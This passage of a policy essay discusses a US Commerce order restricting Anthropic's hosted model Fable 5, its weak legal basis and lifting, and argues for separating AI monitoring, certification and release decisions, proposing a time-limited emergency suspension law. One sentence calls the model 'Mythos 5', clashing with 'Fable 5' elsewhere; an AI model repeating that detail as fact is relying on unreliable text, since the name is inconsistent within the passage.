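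The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of confidential letter that tells a single company it now needs a licence to export something. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exports any technology by answering them. The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but it restricted foreigners from every country. A lawsuit followed within two weeks. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

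On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and named organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic promised in return to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

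The order showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, which would be very valuable if a model were helping people prepare an epidemic. It also showed the drawbacks of acting without agreed rules. Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials had a chance to form a view before the release, but there was no public standard for which results would block it. Barring foreign employees could also have kept some of the engineers who understood the problem from fixing it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

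### Keeping the powers apart

There are reasonable arguments for giving all three powers to one organisation. A company that sees misuse can change a filter within minutes, while a separate regulator would first have to learn what happened. Expertise is also scarce, so an operator, a certifier and a regulator may all want to hire the same few people. Guerra, whom RAND (2026) interviewed for its podcast, built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models while at NIST, then moved to RAND. Separate organisations can also blame one another when something goes wrong.

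These are good reasons to let operators act quickly within their own service, but they don't justify letting a company certify itself. A developer that finds a weakness in its monitoring a week before a launch has to choose between its revenue and a danger that falls mostly on other people. It may well choose honestly, but the public can't tell whether it did. Publishing the test results would help only if someone outside the company had decided what to test.

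A state agency that ran the monitoring, certified it and controlled releases would cause different problems. It could hide its own failures behind secrecy and learn, before publication, what every biologist in the country was working on. Scientists who fear this might move sensitive but legitimate work to open-weight models on their own computers, and the monitoring would then cover less than before. An order that excluded people by nationality has already given foreign researchers a reason to leave, and this would give them another.

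Politics adds to the danger. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. Officials may have acted only on the evidence about the safeguards, but they gave no detailed public reasons and no independent body had reviewed the evidence, so they could not easily show that the dispute had played no part.

For biology, legislators could give the decision on release to a regulator that neither operates monitoring nor sells models. It would rely on certified results and publish its standards in advance, and its decisions could be appealed in court. It would also need an emergency power for use when a delay of days could lead to deaths. A law could let one official suspend a hosted model at once. The company would have to receive the technical evidence within two days, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel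 renewed it. Under such a law, the order against Fable 5 would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Commerce began to ease it, unless officials had persuaded the panel that the danger remained.
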